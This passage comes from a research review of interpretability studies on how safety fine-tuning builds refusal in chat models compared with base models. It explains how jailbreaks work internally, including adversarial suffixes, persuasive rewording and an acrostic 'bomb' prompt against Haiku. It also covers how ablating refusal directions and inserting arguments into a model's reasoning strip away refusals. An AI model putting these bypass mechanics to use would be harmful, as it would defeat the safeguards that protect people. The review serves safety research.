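The 134 are 0.18% of the dictionary, but this can understate how much of the chat model is new, because a crosscoder has limited room and reduces its total error more by filling it with shared features. For example, a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model (1.2 in total) is favoured over a chat-only feature that reduces it by 1.0. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) compared crosscoders on ten models that researchers had fine-tuned to have a known behaviour. BatchTopK crosscoders found a feature responsible for the behaviour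 in only four or five of them, depending on how many features were allowed to be active. A crosscoder with space reserved for unshared features found one in all ten.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves some features for one model by holding the other model's directions for those features at exactly zero. This is useful for finding differences between the models. But the researcher chooses the number of exclusive features in advance, so that number can't be used to measure how many representations fine-tuning created.

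### What the chat-specific features respond to

The 134 features are much easier to interpret than the original 3,176. Several respond to things that a chat model might refuse. Minder and colleagues tested four of them on the same short prompts, with these maximum activations:

| Prompt | Harmful instructions | Harmful content in the user's message | Stereotypes | Sensitive content in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
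| How to build a bomb? | 75.8 | 77.2 | 0 | 64.9 |
| Why are men so evil? | 0 | 14.5 | 53.5 | 55.5 |
| I really don't like french people. | 0 | 20.1 | 47.9 | 43.6 |
| Should sex hurt? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 42.2 |

The chat model seems to distinguish between different reasons for caution, and a fifth feature fires after the model has refused. If refusal depended only on the narrow features, it might well be inconsistent on requests that fall between them. The feature for sensitive content fires on all four prompts, including a reasonable medical question, so it could catch some of those requests but also cause some unnecessary caution. A few hand-written prompts per feature are enough to suggest what each one responds to, but not to show where its boundaries are.

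Other features have less to do with refusal. One responds to false information. It fires at 48.0 on the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and not at all on the claim that it is in Paris. The personal-question feature responds to questions about experiences, emotions and preferences, most strongly when they are about the model itself. It fires at 57.1 on "When were you scared?" but only 15.7 on "When are people scared?" Despite its name, it doesn't detect private information.

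Minder and colleagues also steered the chat model with two of the refusal features on the prompt "How do I make cheese?" The feature for harmful instructions produced a statement that the model couldn't provide instructions, citing complexity and safety. The feature for stereotypes, at five times its maximum strength, produced a warning about harmful generalisations. Both responses then went on to discuss making cheese. The features clearly influence what kind of refusal the model gives, at least on this prompt.

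Minder and colleagues ran a larger test of how much of the difference between the two models such features account for. They took the base model's middle-layer activations, added the chat-side contributions of a chosen set of features, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then compared the predictions with the real chat model's using KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Adding every feature in the dictionary closed 59% of the gap over whole responses and 78% over roughly the first nine tokens, where the two models differ most.

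For the new crosscoder, they ranked the 3,176 features with the highest Δ scores and added either the top or the bottom half. The top half closed 50% of the gap over those early tokens and the bottom half closed 6%, so the score does identify features that matter for chat behaviour. It didn't in the original crosscoder, where the bottom half closed slightly more of the gap than the top half. But only 134 of the new crosscoder's features are chat-only, so the base model also has most of the 1,588 features in the top half to some degree, and the 50% doesn't measure the effect of wholly new features alone.

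Some features may also be chat-specific only because the base model hasn't learned the chat format. Developers mark the turns of a conversation with special template tokens, and 40% of the chat-only features fire mainly on these. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's only at the template tokens brought the predictions at least as close to the chat model's as adding the top half of the features did. Little in pretraining would teach a base model what these tokens mean. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* avoided Gemma's official template because the template often broke the base model.

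That explanation works best for the feature that fires after a refusal, since 97% of its activations are on template tokens. It works less well for the features for harmful instructions (27%), personal questions (28%) and false information (16%), which fire mostly on ordinary words. Even for these features, though, the base model's input is a conversation in an unfamiliar format.

### Dictionaries trained on the difference

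Three of the same researchers soon questioned whether the comparison needed a crosscoder. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025), they trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference x_chat − x_base for each token. Anything the two models represent identically cancels out, so the autoencoder can use all its features to represent what changed. They also trained a separate autoencoder on the chat model alone and used latent scaling to identify its chat-specific features. Both methods found many more chat-specific features than the crosscoder did.

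The difference dictionary also captured more of the behaviour. In the same kind of test, its full reconstruction closed 88% of the gap between the base and chat models' predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. The part of the difference that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also closed 60% of the gap on its own, so the crosscoder missed about as much relevant information as it captured. The part that the difference dictionary failed to reconstruct closed 30%.

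Features with ν below 0.3 or 0.6 closed only about 10% to 20% of the gap when they came from the crosscoder or the chat model's autoencoder, but roughly 40% to 60% when they came from the difference dictionary. To check whether the difference dictionary did better simply because it had more such features, Dumas and colleagues tested a much smaller one with 2,304 features. Its features below the same cutoffs still closed 37% and 55% of the gap.

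This is good evidence that the crosscoder had underestimated how much fine-tuning changes. It is weaker evidence that the changes are new representations, because a difference dictionary also learns old features that have become stronger. In the earlier toy example, amplification raises an existing refusal feature from 0.2 to 4. The difference is 3.8 along the old direction, so the dictionary will learn that direction as a feature. Latent scaling then gives ν = 0.2/4 = 0.05, well below the cutoff of 0.3. A direction that fine-tuning had created from nothing would have ν = 0. Both count as chat-specific, although the amplified direction is reused from pretraining.

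### New features or old ones in new contexts

The crosscoder has the same weakness, and fixing the penalty doesn't remove it. If both models represent a concept along one direction, but the chat model also uses it in contexts where the base model doesn't, a single feature can't describe this, because a crosscoder gives each feature one strength for both models. Minder and colleagues point out that the ideal crosscoder would use a shared feature where both models use the concept, and a chat-only feature pointing the same way where only the chat model does. Reuse in new contexts should therefore produce a chat-only label. They list their inability to tell such features from wholly new ones as a significant limitation.

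This happens in practice. In 60% of the 109 pairs of near-identical features in the original crosscoder, the two features fired mainly in different contexts, as if the two models had the same concept but used it on different occasions. A controlled experiment with Gemma 2 2B had a similar result. Fine-tuning taught the model to swap "blue" and "green" half of the time. This presumably required no new concept of colour, yet a standard crosscoder assigned the fine-tuned model an exclusive feature for blue and green. The same crosscoder also contained a shared feature for the two colours, with a cosine similarity of 0.91 to the exclusive one.

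Looking for such twins is one way to separate the two readings. If a chat-only feature is an old feature in new contexts, some feature with a substantial base direction should point almost the same way. Minder and colleagues searched for twins of the chat-only features in the BatchTopK crosscoder, among features with Δ below 0.6, and found none with a cosine above 0.9. They offer this as evidence that decoupling is rarer under BatchTopK. It also seems to count against the simplest kind of reuse for all 134 features. A chat-only feature could still be a combination of several old ones or an old direction that fine-tuning has rotated somewhat, or the base model may use the concept too rarely for the crosscoder to give it a feature.

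The autoencoder trained on the chat model alone has one feature for a concept wherever the chat model uses it, so ν should be higher when the base model uses the concept in some of the same contexts. As Dumas and colleagues note, this method tends to miss features that the chat model reuses in new contexts. It still found many more chat-specific features than the crosscoder did, which is probably the best evidence for new representations. However, a concept that was merely rare before fine-tuning would also be counted as chat-specific. If the chat model uses a feature equally strongly on ten tokens and the base model uses it on only one of them, ν is 0.1. Refusals may well be an example, since they are uncommon on the web and common in chat transcripts.

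Dumas and colleagues also tried the reverse, using a dictionary trained on the base model to look for features that the chat model activates much more. If fine-tuning mainly amplified existing features, this should reveal them easily, but the features they found weren't interpretable. Dumas and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including interference from template tokens and a dictionary that was too small or undertrained, so the failure is only weak evidence against reuse.

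A more direct approach is to look at what a feature does in the base model. The code repository *Tied Crosscoder*, by aranguri, implements a crosscoder variant that lets the same feature fire at different times in the base and chat models, and is meant to show how chat behaviour arises from the base model. In a tied crosscoder trained on Gemma 2 2B, one feature fires when the assistant refuses a user, and on ordinary text the base model activates it where people decline requests or won't answer questions. Another refusal feature fires in the base model on legal and medical disclaimers. These examples are hand-picked, and the design encourages the crosscoder to group related concepts, but they are the kind of match one would expect if fine-tuning reused existing features, and a wholly new feature wouldn't show it.

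Steering the base model with a chat-only feature would also help. If the feature made the base model write a refusal, it would be hard to call new. Minder and colleagues ran their modified activations only through the later layers of the chat model, which fine-tuning had already trained to respond to the chat model's own features. If the feature failed to produce a refusal in the base model, that would be less informative, given Ward and colleagues' result on backtracking.

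### Pruning the weights behind harmful answers

All of these methods compare activations, whereas Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared weights in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They asked which individual weights a model needs to write a harmful answer, and whether those weights can be removed without the model losing other abilities.

They collected harmful answers from versions of each model whose safeguards they had disabled, and gave each weight w a score:

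s = w × ∂L/∂w

L is the model's loss on a harmful answer, which is high when the model assigns the answer a low probability. Setting the weight to zero changes L by about −s. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score of −0.1, so removing it would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer less likely. Orgad and colleagues set the weights with the most negative scores to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary instructions. In their main experiments, this removed 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

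They tested whether the model could still produce harmful answers when its refusals were bypassed, and a classifier scored each response from 0 to 1 for how harmful and usable it was. A harder version also disabled the model's refusal mechanism. They then looked for the largest reduction in harmfulness that lowered accuracy on trivia questions by at most five percentage points. If harmful answers depend on the same weights as everything else the model does, that reduction should be small.

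| Model or training stage | Reduction with refusals bypassed | Reduction with the refusal mechanism also disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 47.5% | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 92.2% | 82.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B, main pretraining | 37.1% | not tested |
| OLMo-3-7B, mid-training | 46.4% | not tested |
| OLMo-3-7B, long-context training | 70.4% | not tested |
| OLMo-3-7B, supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
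| OLMo-3-7B, preference training | 98.0% | 83.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B, reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 72.8% |

The last column helps distinguish a change in refusal from a change in the ability to answer. After supervised fine-tuning, in which OLMo learns from example responses, pruning mostly makes the model refuse more, and much of the benefit disappears when refusal is disabled. After preference training, in which it learns to favour better responses over worse ones, most of the benefit remains even with refusal disabled. Orgad and colleagues conclude that training first installs a refusal gate and then reorganises the weights behind it, so that harmful answers depend on a small, separable set of weights.

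The control experiments make it unlikely that pruning alone explains this result. Removing the same number of random weights of similar size did almost nothing, and weights selected for factual knowledge couldn't be removed without damaging other abilities. Removing weights selected using one type of harm, such as malware, also reduced harmful answers of other types, such as hate speech, so the separable set isn't specific to individual topics.

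The link to safety training is less certain. OLMo's figure rises from 37.1% to 70.4% before fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-14B already reaches 93.5% as a base model, which Orgad and colleagues attribute to refusals it learned in pretraining. Mistral-7B's chat version, which had instruction tuning without explicit safety training, reaches only 12.2% with refusal disabled, so learning to follow instructions doesn't seem to be enough. But OLMo's training stages differ in more than their safety data, and Orgad and colleagues say a more controlled study is needed to establish the cause.

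They also write that alignment training "restructures the internal encoding of harmfulness", which goes further than their experiments show. The weights they removed help the model produce harmful answers. Without them, the chat models could still mostly recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them, although Llama began to label 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%. Training can also change which weights a behaviour depends on without changing the directions in the activations. The results are strong evidence that a chat model is more than a base model with a refusal mechanism added, but they don't show that it represents harm in a new way.

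## The view that recognition is inherited and the refusal decision is built later

Orgad and colleagues' pruning results leave open whether fine-tuning changes how a model represents harm or only what the model does about it. On the intermediate view, fine-tuning mostly changes what the model does, by adding a refusal decision to the recognition of harm learned in pretraining.

### A weight change that acts on unsafe inputs

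An early version of this idea came from comparing a model's weights before and after safety fine-tuning. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on an artificial language. Each input combined a task with material to perform it on, and whether the input was unsafe depended on the combination. In English, for example, designing a bomb is unsafe, but designing a bicycle or recounting the history of bombs isn't. The model learned the language first and then how to follow instructions. Safety fine-tuning started from this instruction-following model rather than the base model, and taught it to output a fixed "null" token for unsafe inputs.

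Jain and colleagues took a weight matrix from late in the model and subtracted its old values from its new ones. A singular value decomposition splits this change into simple parts:

ΔW = W_after − W_before = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part takes the component of the incoming activation along a direction vᵢ, multiplies it by σᵢ, and writes the result along another direction uᵢ. The v directions span the row space of ΔW, which contains everything the change responds to. If a is an activation scaled to length 1, the response of part i is σᵢ(vᵢ·a). For example, if σ₁ = 2, an unsafe input with a component of 0.9 along v₁ produces a response of 1.8, and a safe input with a component of 0.05 produces 0.1. Jain and colleagues calculated these responses for the 15 largest parts and found that they were large for unsafe inputs and almost zero for safe ones.

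They also found that the u directions lay mostly outside the space of outputs that the old matrix could produce. Such a layer usually has several times as many outputs as inputs, so the old matrix can't reach most of the output space, and a random direction would lie mostly outside its range too. It is more informative that the effect was stronger than after ordinary instruction training.

So the weight change responds to something that already distinguishes unsafe inputs when they reach the layer, and it adds something the old weights didn't produce. This is close to the intermediate view. However, fine-tuning also changed the earlier layers, which may have created some of that distinction. Jain and colleagues ran similar checks on Llama 2 and Llama 3, but they compared base models with chat models, so their results include the effects of all fine-tuning, not just the safety part.

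Jain and colleagues also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Successful jailbreaks produced hardly any response from ΔW, and their activations resembled those of safe inputs. The researchers concluded that the model processes these prompts as if they were safe.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Zhao and colleagues found that the answer depends on which token one examines. Their steering test, described earlier, suggested that chat models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. They also compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the last token of the chat template that follows it. At each token and layer, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. They then scored other requests:

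s(x) = cos(x, mean for refused harmful requests) − cos(x, mean for answered harmless requests)

A positive score means that the request looks more like the refused harmful ones. Cases where the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one help show whether the score tracks harmfulness or refusal. In both kinds of case, scores at the end of the request mostly matched whether the request was harmful, while scores at the end of the template followed whether the model refused. This held for chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

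The template tokens also affect behaviour. When Zhao and colleagues removed those that follow the request, refusals of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85% in Llama 2, from 96% to 59% in Llama 3, and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2. Since models learn these tokens mainly in fine-tuning, fine-tuning may well have built any part of refusal that depends on them. But the models still refused most harmful requests without them.

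Jailbreaks that used adversarial suffixes (strings of tokens optimised to make the model comply) or elaborate prompt templates generally lowered the refusal score, but in some cases the harmfulness score stayed high. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harmfulness score as well. A jailbreak can therefore work by getting the model to comply with a request it still recognises as harmful, or by keeping it from recognising the harm at all.

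Steering Llama 3 along the harmfulness direction made it refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, so the link from recognition to refusal seems strong in that model. The effect was much weaker in the other two models. Reblitz-Richardson had mixed results when repeating the test in which a model is asked whether a prompt could cause harm. Steering along a harm direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the Llama figure fell to zero in a stricter version that matched steering strength and included a random direction for comparison. The causal evidence for a separate harmfulness direction is therefore less consistent than the clustering suggests.

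Zhao and colleagues studied only chat models and left tracking harmfulness through training to future work. Finding out whether recognition or the refusal decision came first requires comparing a chat model with its base model.

### Which directions carry over from the base model

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared how base and fine-tuned models represent truthfulness and refusal. They computed a truthfulness direction by subtracting a model's average activation on false statements, such as one placing Seattle in France, from its average on true ones. The directions from base Llama-3.1-8B and its fine-tuned versions were very similar. A probe built from the base model classified the chat model's activations about as accurately as the chat model's own probe, with differences of less than four percentage points on six datasets. Steering with the base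 model's direction also flipped the chat model's true-or-false answers about as well as using the chat model's own direction.

The refusal directions had very low cosines with the base model's. Du and colleagues then tested whether the base model's direction could still control refusal in two fine-tuned models. One was Meta's chat model. The other, Tülu 3 SFT, had been through supervised fine-tuning only. The table gives the share of responses that began with a refusal:

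| Model and test | No intervention | Its own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's chat model, harmful requests, direction ablated | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Meta's chat model, harmless requests, direction added | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Tülu 3 SFT, harmful requests, direction ablated | 99% | 79% | 99% |
| Tülu 3 SFT, harmless requests, direction added | 1% | 100% | 85% |

Du and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changes the refusal direction. The results for Meta's model fit this conclusion well, but the last row is harder to reconcile with it. The base model's direction made Tülu refuse 85% of harmless requests and made the base model refuse 59% of them. So that direction is related to refusal, and it still affects at least one fine-tuned model. We can't tell when the effect disappears by comparing the two fine-tuned models, because different developers trained them separately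 from the same base model, using different data.

The cosines may also be misleading, because Du and colleagues picked whichever layer and token gave the most effective refusal direction in each model. If the layers differed, the cosine could be low even if fine-tuning had changed little. Truthfulness is a reasonable example of something a model recognises, but they didn't test whether recognition of harm carries over.

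Reblitz-Richardson's preprint comes closer to that because it follows OLMo-3 through its training stages and compares directions at a fixed layer. It measures moral content using stories about everyday actions, fables, and short first-person statements. In one illustrative pair, a driver stops to help a fallen cyclist in the moral version and slows down behind a cyclist at a traffic light in the neutral one. For each kind of text, Reblitz-Richardson averaged activations over the words of each passage and subtracted the neutral average from the moral one. The three resulting directions are distinct and together span a three-dimensional "moral subspace".

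This subspace forms early in pretraining. Its cosine similarity with its final pretrained form is 0.869 after 1,000 steps and reaches 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then rotates it by about 40 degrees, which lowers its cosine similarity with the base model's subspace to 0.757. The similarity stays at 0.757 to 0.759 through preference training and reinforcement learning.

For refusal, Reblitz-Richardson used 400 harmful and 400 harmless prompts and took the difference between the mean activations for the two sets at the last template token before the reply. This gives the "refusal gate" in the chat model and a possible precursor in the base model. The cosine similarity between these two directions is 0.155 (95% confidence interval 0.147 to 0.162), which is about twice the stricter chance threshold of 0.070 mentioned earlier but far too low for them to be the same direction.

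Noise can't explain the low cosine, because directions computed from separate halves of the prompts agreed with a reliability of 0.99. Over 13 late pretraining checkpoints, the precursor settled into its final form without steadily approaching the gate, and the cosine between them stayed between 0.139 and 0.155. Unlike the precursor, the gate lies among the directions along which the chat model's activations vary least. The spare coordinate in the earlier toy example would look roughly like this in a real model.

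The fair comparison for the gate's cosine of 0.155 is the moral subspace's 0.757, because both were measured between a base model and a fine-tuned one. Reblitz-Richardson often uses the moral subspace's 0.999 instead, but that figure was measured between two points in pretraining. The gap is still large with the fair comparison. In terms of squared length, a cosine of 0.757 means that 57% of the direction is shared, while a cosine of 0.155 means that about 2% is. Fine-tuning still moved a good deal of the moral content elsewhere, so "inherited" shouldn't be taken to mean unchanged.

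A more serious problem with the comparison is that the two measurements are taken at different kinds of token. Moral content is measured on ordinary words, which the base model handles well, while the gate is measured on a template token whose function the model learns in fine-tuning. Any contrast measured at that token might change a lot between the base and chat models. One could check by computing a direction there for something unrelated, such as the difference between questions about cooking and questions about sport. If its cosine between the two models were also near 0.15, the low value would be better explained by the token than by refusal.

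It's also unclear whether the base model's direction is a precursor of refusal. A base model doesn't reliably refuse harmful requests, so the difference between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts probably reflects mostly harm. If Zhao and colleagues are right, the same difference at the end of the chat model's template reflects mostly refusal. The cosine of 0.155 would then compare harm in the base model with refusal in the chat model. This is decent evidence that the gate isn't just the base model's harm direction reused. The base model could still have its own refusal direction, but finding it would require comparing prompts that the base model refuses with prompts that it answers.

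### What the refusal decision depends on

If fine-tuning built the gate, one would like to know which inherited knowledge the gate responds to. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo-3 with pairs of closely matched requests, such as one for help embezzling from an employer and one for help keeping honest records of the employer's money. The test transplants activations from one request into the model's run on the other and measures how far this moves the activation at the template token along the refusal direction. It then repeats the transplant with only the part of the activation that lies along the k strongest moral directions, drawn from a broader set of 16:

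R(k) = (movement when transplanting k moral directions) / (movement when transplanting everything)

The same procedure works for moral judgement, using a direction that separates approving from disapproving verdicts.

| Moral directions transplanted | R for moral judgement | R for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Transplanting more moral directions keeps increasing the effect on judgement, but the effect on refusal levels off after three. Transplanting a single harm direction has an effect of 0.33 on refusal, at least as large as that of transplanting all 16 moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on harm and not on the rest of the model's moral knowledge.

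The second half of that conclusion has more support than the first. The harm direction accounts for only a third of the effect, so most of what moves the gate is still unidentified. The sample is also small. Over 42 pairs, the share of the effect that passes through the moral subspace differs by 0.21 between judgement and refusal, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.39. By the study's own planning estimate, it would take about 140 pairs to settle whether the two differ. The test also measures movement along an internal direction, not refusals. In a related test, OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the requests with the most harmful intent, so there was little refusal to explain.

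Reblitz-Richardson followed the moral subspace through pretraining and showed that the model largely inherits it. But about three-quarters of what moves the gate lies outside the moral directions, so this evidence for inheritance concerns knowledge that refusal in OLMo-3 mostly doesn't use. The harm direction would be the natural one to follow through training, but the study doesn't do that.

Results differed in other model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, transplanting the moral directions moved refusal as much as judgement (0.85 and 0.79), and transplanting the harm direction alone gave only 0.59. Ablating Llama's refusal direction cut refusals from 90% to about 48% and lowered accuracy on moral judgements from 75% to 60%. Ablating random directions left accuracy at about 75%. In OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5-7B, ablating the refusal direction removed refusals entirely and changed judgement no more than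 random ablations did. The transplant test on Qwen was inconclusive, with only 19 pairs.

Llama's refusals therefore seem to draw on much more of its moral knowledge than OLMo-3's do. This could support the reuse view, although in Du and colleagues' experiments the base model's refusal direction had almost no effect on the same Llama chat model. A new refusal direction with broad connections to knowledge from pretraining would explain both results.

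GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, fits this view least well. Reblitz-Richardson didn't run the transplant test on it. Its refusal direction is more closely aligned with harm than with other moral content, but no single direction removed its refusals without making its output incoherent. Inserting an argument into its reasoning that a request was dangerous made it refuse 7 of 7 harmless requests, and inserting an argument that a request was legitimate made it comply with 6 of 10 harmful ones (5 of 10 on a repeat). In a model like this, the refusal decision may not be settled by the end of the prompt, so a direction measured there could miss much of it.

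### A general feature for harmful requests

The studies so far treat harm as one direction or a few. Lindsey and colleagues' study of Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests a more detailed structure. In one example, Haiku refuses to write an advertisement about cleaning with bleach and ammonia because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. Haiku's refusals very often begin with "I", so Lindsey and colleagues traced which features led the model to produce that word. They then repeated the analysis on 200 varied harmful prompts and found several dozen consistently influential features.

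These features fall into two groups. One group responds to particular dangers, such as backdoors in computer security, and is active mostly on the kind of text found in pretraining data. The other responds to many kinds of harmful request, typically in conversations between a user and the assistant. Features in the first group activate features in the second, which lead to refusal. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches the model many separate categories of harm, and that fine-tuning combines them into a general representation of a harmful request.

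Lindsey and colleagues found some causal evidence for the connections by studying a jailbreak. The prompt hides the word "bomb" in the initials of four other words and asks how to make one. Haiku writes "BOMB", begins to give instructions, and only then refuses. When the researchers strongly activated a bomb-making feature on the word "BOMB", the harmful-request features also became active, and the model could refuse immediately. Features for the word "bomb" in general contexts had much less effect, raising the chance of refusal to at most 6%.

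A follow-up on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a related refusal in which the model again assembles the word from its letters. Here there seemed to be no feature for making a bomb, and features for bombs and weapons activated the harmful-request features without it. This fits the idea of a general feature with many inputs, but it also means the route in the first example isn't always necessary.

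Zhao and colleagues provide some independent support. In the chat models they studied, harmfulness directions differed between categories of risk, while refusal directions were more alike across categories. One would expect this if many representations of harm feed into a shared refusal decision.

The evidence that fine-tuning created the general feature is much weaker than the evidence that the feature exists. Lindsey and colleagues studied the finished model and used the kind of text that activates each feature to infer when it arose. A feature that responds mostly to conversations with an assistant may well come from fine-tuning, but it could also be an older feature, perhaps for one character asking another to do something terrible, that fine-tuning adapted to the chat format. They also report that dictionaries trained only on pretraining text had very few refusal features. However, Kissane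 and colleagues found with Qwen that a dictionary trained on general text can miss a feature for harmful requests even when the model has one. Lindsey and colleagues call the evidence "suggestive" where they present it, but write in their discussion that the model "appears to have formed a new abstraction".

The same study describes a similar arrangement for questions about unfamiliar people. In Haiku, features that are active in any conversation with a user switch on "can't answer" features by default. Features for well-known people and topics suppress these "can't answer" features, so the model answers a question about Michael Jordan but not one about an invented name. Knowledge of who is famous comes from pretraining, but the link between the conversation format and the "can't answer" features probably comes from fine-tuning, since ordinary web text is unlikely to teach it. This may be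 a clearer example of the intermediate view than refusing harmful requests. However, the interventions had to be very strong to have much effect, which suggests that the features are only part of the mechanism.

### Whether this differs from reuse

Suppose that a base model has separate features for weapons, fraud and hacking, with strengths h₁, h₂ and h₃, and that fine-tuning adds a harmful-request feature computed from them:

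g = max(0, w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ − b)

The base model already had every component of g, which supports the reuse view, but nothing in it computed g, so one can also say that fine-tuning created a new representation. To this extent, the disagreement is about what to call a representation.

But the weights also determine which requests the model refuses. If the safety data includes weapons and fraud but no hacking, fine-tuning may leave w₃ at zero. The chat model would then represent a hacking request as clearly as the base model did, and comply with it. If the base model instead had a general harm feature that responded to all three, fine-tuning could connect that feature to refusal using examples about weapons alone, and the model would refuse hacking requests too. So the question is whether the base model already has a general harm feature or only separate features that fine-tuning has to connect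 to refusal.

The evidence is mixed on whether recognition is general or made up of separate parts. OLMo-3's moral subspace is fairly general, since it draws on stories, fables and plain statements, but the model's refusals make little use of it. Haiku's features and Zhao and colleagues' category-specific directions suggest separate parts, though both results are from chat models. In Jain and colleagues' artificial language, a weight change with only a few important directions was enough to pick out unsafe inputs. This suggests more general recognition, but that language is far simpler than the range of requests chat models receive.

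The evidence that chat models have a refusal mechanism distinct from their recognition of harm is fairly strong, and fine-tuning likely built much of that mechanism. It is less certain that the recognition is inherited, because the studies that directly compare base and chat models measured truthfulness and moral content, not the harmfulness of requests. OLMo-3's published checkpoints would allow a more direct test. Researchers could extract Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction for each category of risk at every stage, then check whether the directions exist before fine-tuning and whether they already share a common component.

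## Whether models refuse before any safety training

Researchers who compare base and chat models often assume that only the chat model refuses. Arditi and colleagues, for example, described refusal as a behaviour that models develop only in fine-tuning. But if base models already refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning may only need to strengthen something they learned in pretraining.

### Refusals in three base models

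*Base LLMs refuse too* (2024) reports the first detailed test, though Qi and colleagues had already recorded some refusals by the base versions of Llama 2 7B and the first Gemma 7B. Kissane and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to base and chat versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They counted a response as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI", and also read completions by hand as a check. On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests, and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless requests.

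A base model needs some sign that it is continuing a conversation, so the prompts marked the user's and the assistant's turns. Qwen's base model worked with Qwen's own chat template. Gemma's base model mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense with Gemma's template, so Kissane and colleagues altered the template slightly. Vicuna, the chat version of LLaMA 1, normally receives an introductory text about a helpful and polite AI assistant. They left this text out when prompting the LLaMA 1 base model, to keep the prompt from influencing its responses too much.

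The low refusal rate on harmless requests is as important as the high rate on harmful ones. The model refuses harmful requests sixteen times as often as harmless ones, so its refusals must already depend in some way on the content of the request. This looks like the amplification case in the earlier toy example.

Kissane and colleagues tested whether base models and their chat versions refuse by the same means. They extracted a refusal direction from each model, using 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. Adding either direction at a single layer made the base models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, but also made them refuse harmless ones. Ablating the refusal direction at every layer and token nearly eliminated refusal in the Qwen and Gemma base models. The researchers concluded that in these two families, fine-tuning reinforces a mechanism the base model already uses.

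The ablation is better evidence for this than the steering. Joad and colleagues found that steering along different directions can produce nearly the same refusals, and Kissane and colleagues report no comparison with a random direction of equal strength. Ablation removes a behaviour that the base model had before fine-tuning, so the base model must have relied on something that overlaps with the direction. The overlap could still be partial, as it was for Galichin and colleagues' rebuilt direction.

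### Refusals copied from other chatbots

Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 both came out after ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022. After that release, people posted chatbot conversations widely online, and a base model trained on those pages could have learned to refuse by imitating a fine-tuned model.

Some developers also add this kind of text deliberately. The technical report on Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, describes using Qwen models to write pretraining text. Qwen2's pretraining data also included instruction data, as with earlier Qwen models, which might be why base Qwen 1.5 could follow a chat template. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce unsafe content, which could have a similar effect. Removing pages where someone answers a dangerous question would make refusals a larger share of the remaining responses to such questions.

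LLaMA 1 is a useful comparison because its web text predates ChatGPT. The rest of its training data, including code and books, is less than 10% of the total and is unlikely to contain chatbot refusals. Its base model still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were often short and blunt, while Vicuna's came with long moral explanations. Steering along the base model's direction often produced what Kissane and colleagues call an "incompetent refusal", in which the model responds that it doesn't understand the request or can't help.

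LLaMA 1 also differed internally from the newer models. Adding a refusal direction still made the base model refuse more, but ablating the direction didn't stop its refusals. In Vicuna, ablation worked only with Vicuna's own refusal direction, not the base model's. This suggests that fine-tuning changed the refusal mechanism more in LLaMA 1 than in the newer models. The results may also reflect LLaMA 1's weaker general abilities, since the base model sometimes just repeated the instruction.

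Incompetent refusals might be a response to a request's difficulty rather than its harmfulness. Harmful requests often call for specialist knowledge, whereas the harmless instructions in these experiments come from Alpaca, a collection of mostly everyday tasks. A base model that simulates an ordinary person might decline to explain how to write a computer virus because that person wouldn't know how, just as it would decline to explain how to write a compiler. Testing LLaMA 1 on harmless requests of matching difficulty would show whether it responds to harm or to difficulty. Without that test, the gap between how often it refuses harmful and harmless requests is weaker evidence that it links harm to refusal than it first appears.

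After a reader questioned whether these were pure base models, Kissane and colleagues tested Pythia 12B, a model trained on the Pile, a public dataset. It refused only 13% of harmful requests when the prompt used plain labels for the user and the assistant. Adding Vicuna's introductory text raised the refusal rate to 100%, though many of those refusals were incompetent.

That text asks for helpful, detailed and polite answers and doesn't mention safety. Perhaps it shows that an AI assistant is speaking, and Pythia predicts that such an assistant would refuse. But it might also make Pythia decline nearly everything, which can't be ruled out because Kissane and colleagues give no refusal rate for harmless requests with this prompt. The refusal rate depends on the prompt as much as on the model. They warn against relying heavily on the exact rates, because small edits to a prompt can change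 a base model's output considerably.

LLaMA 1 and Pythia are good evidence that a model can learn to refuse requests without examples of modern chatbot refusals in its training data, but much weaker evidence that a model can learn from human text alone to refuse the way chat models do.

### Newer base models

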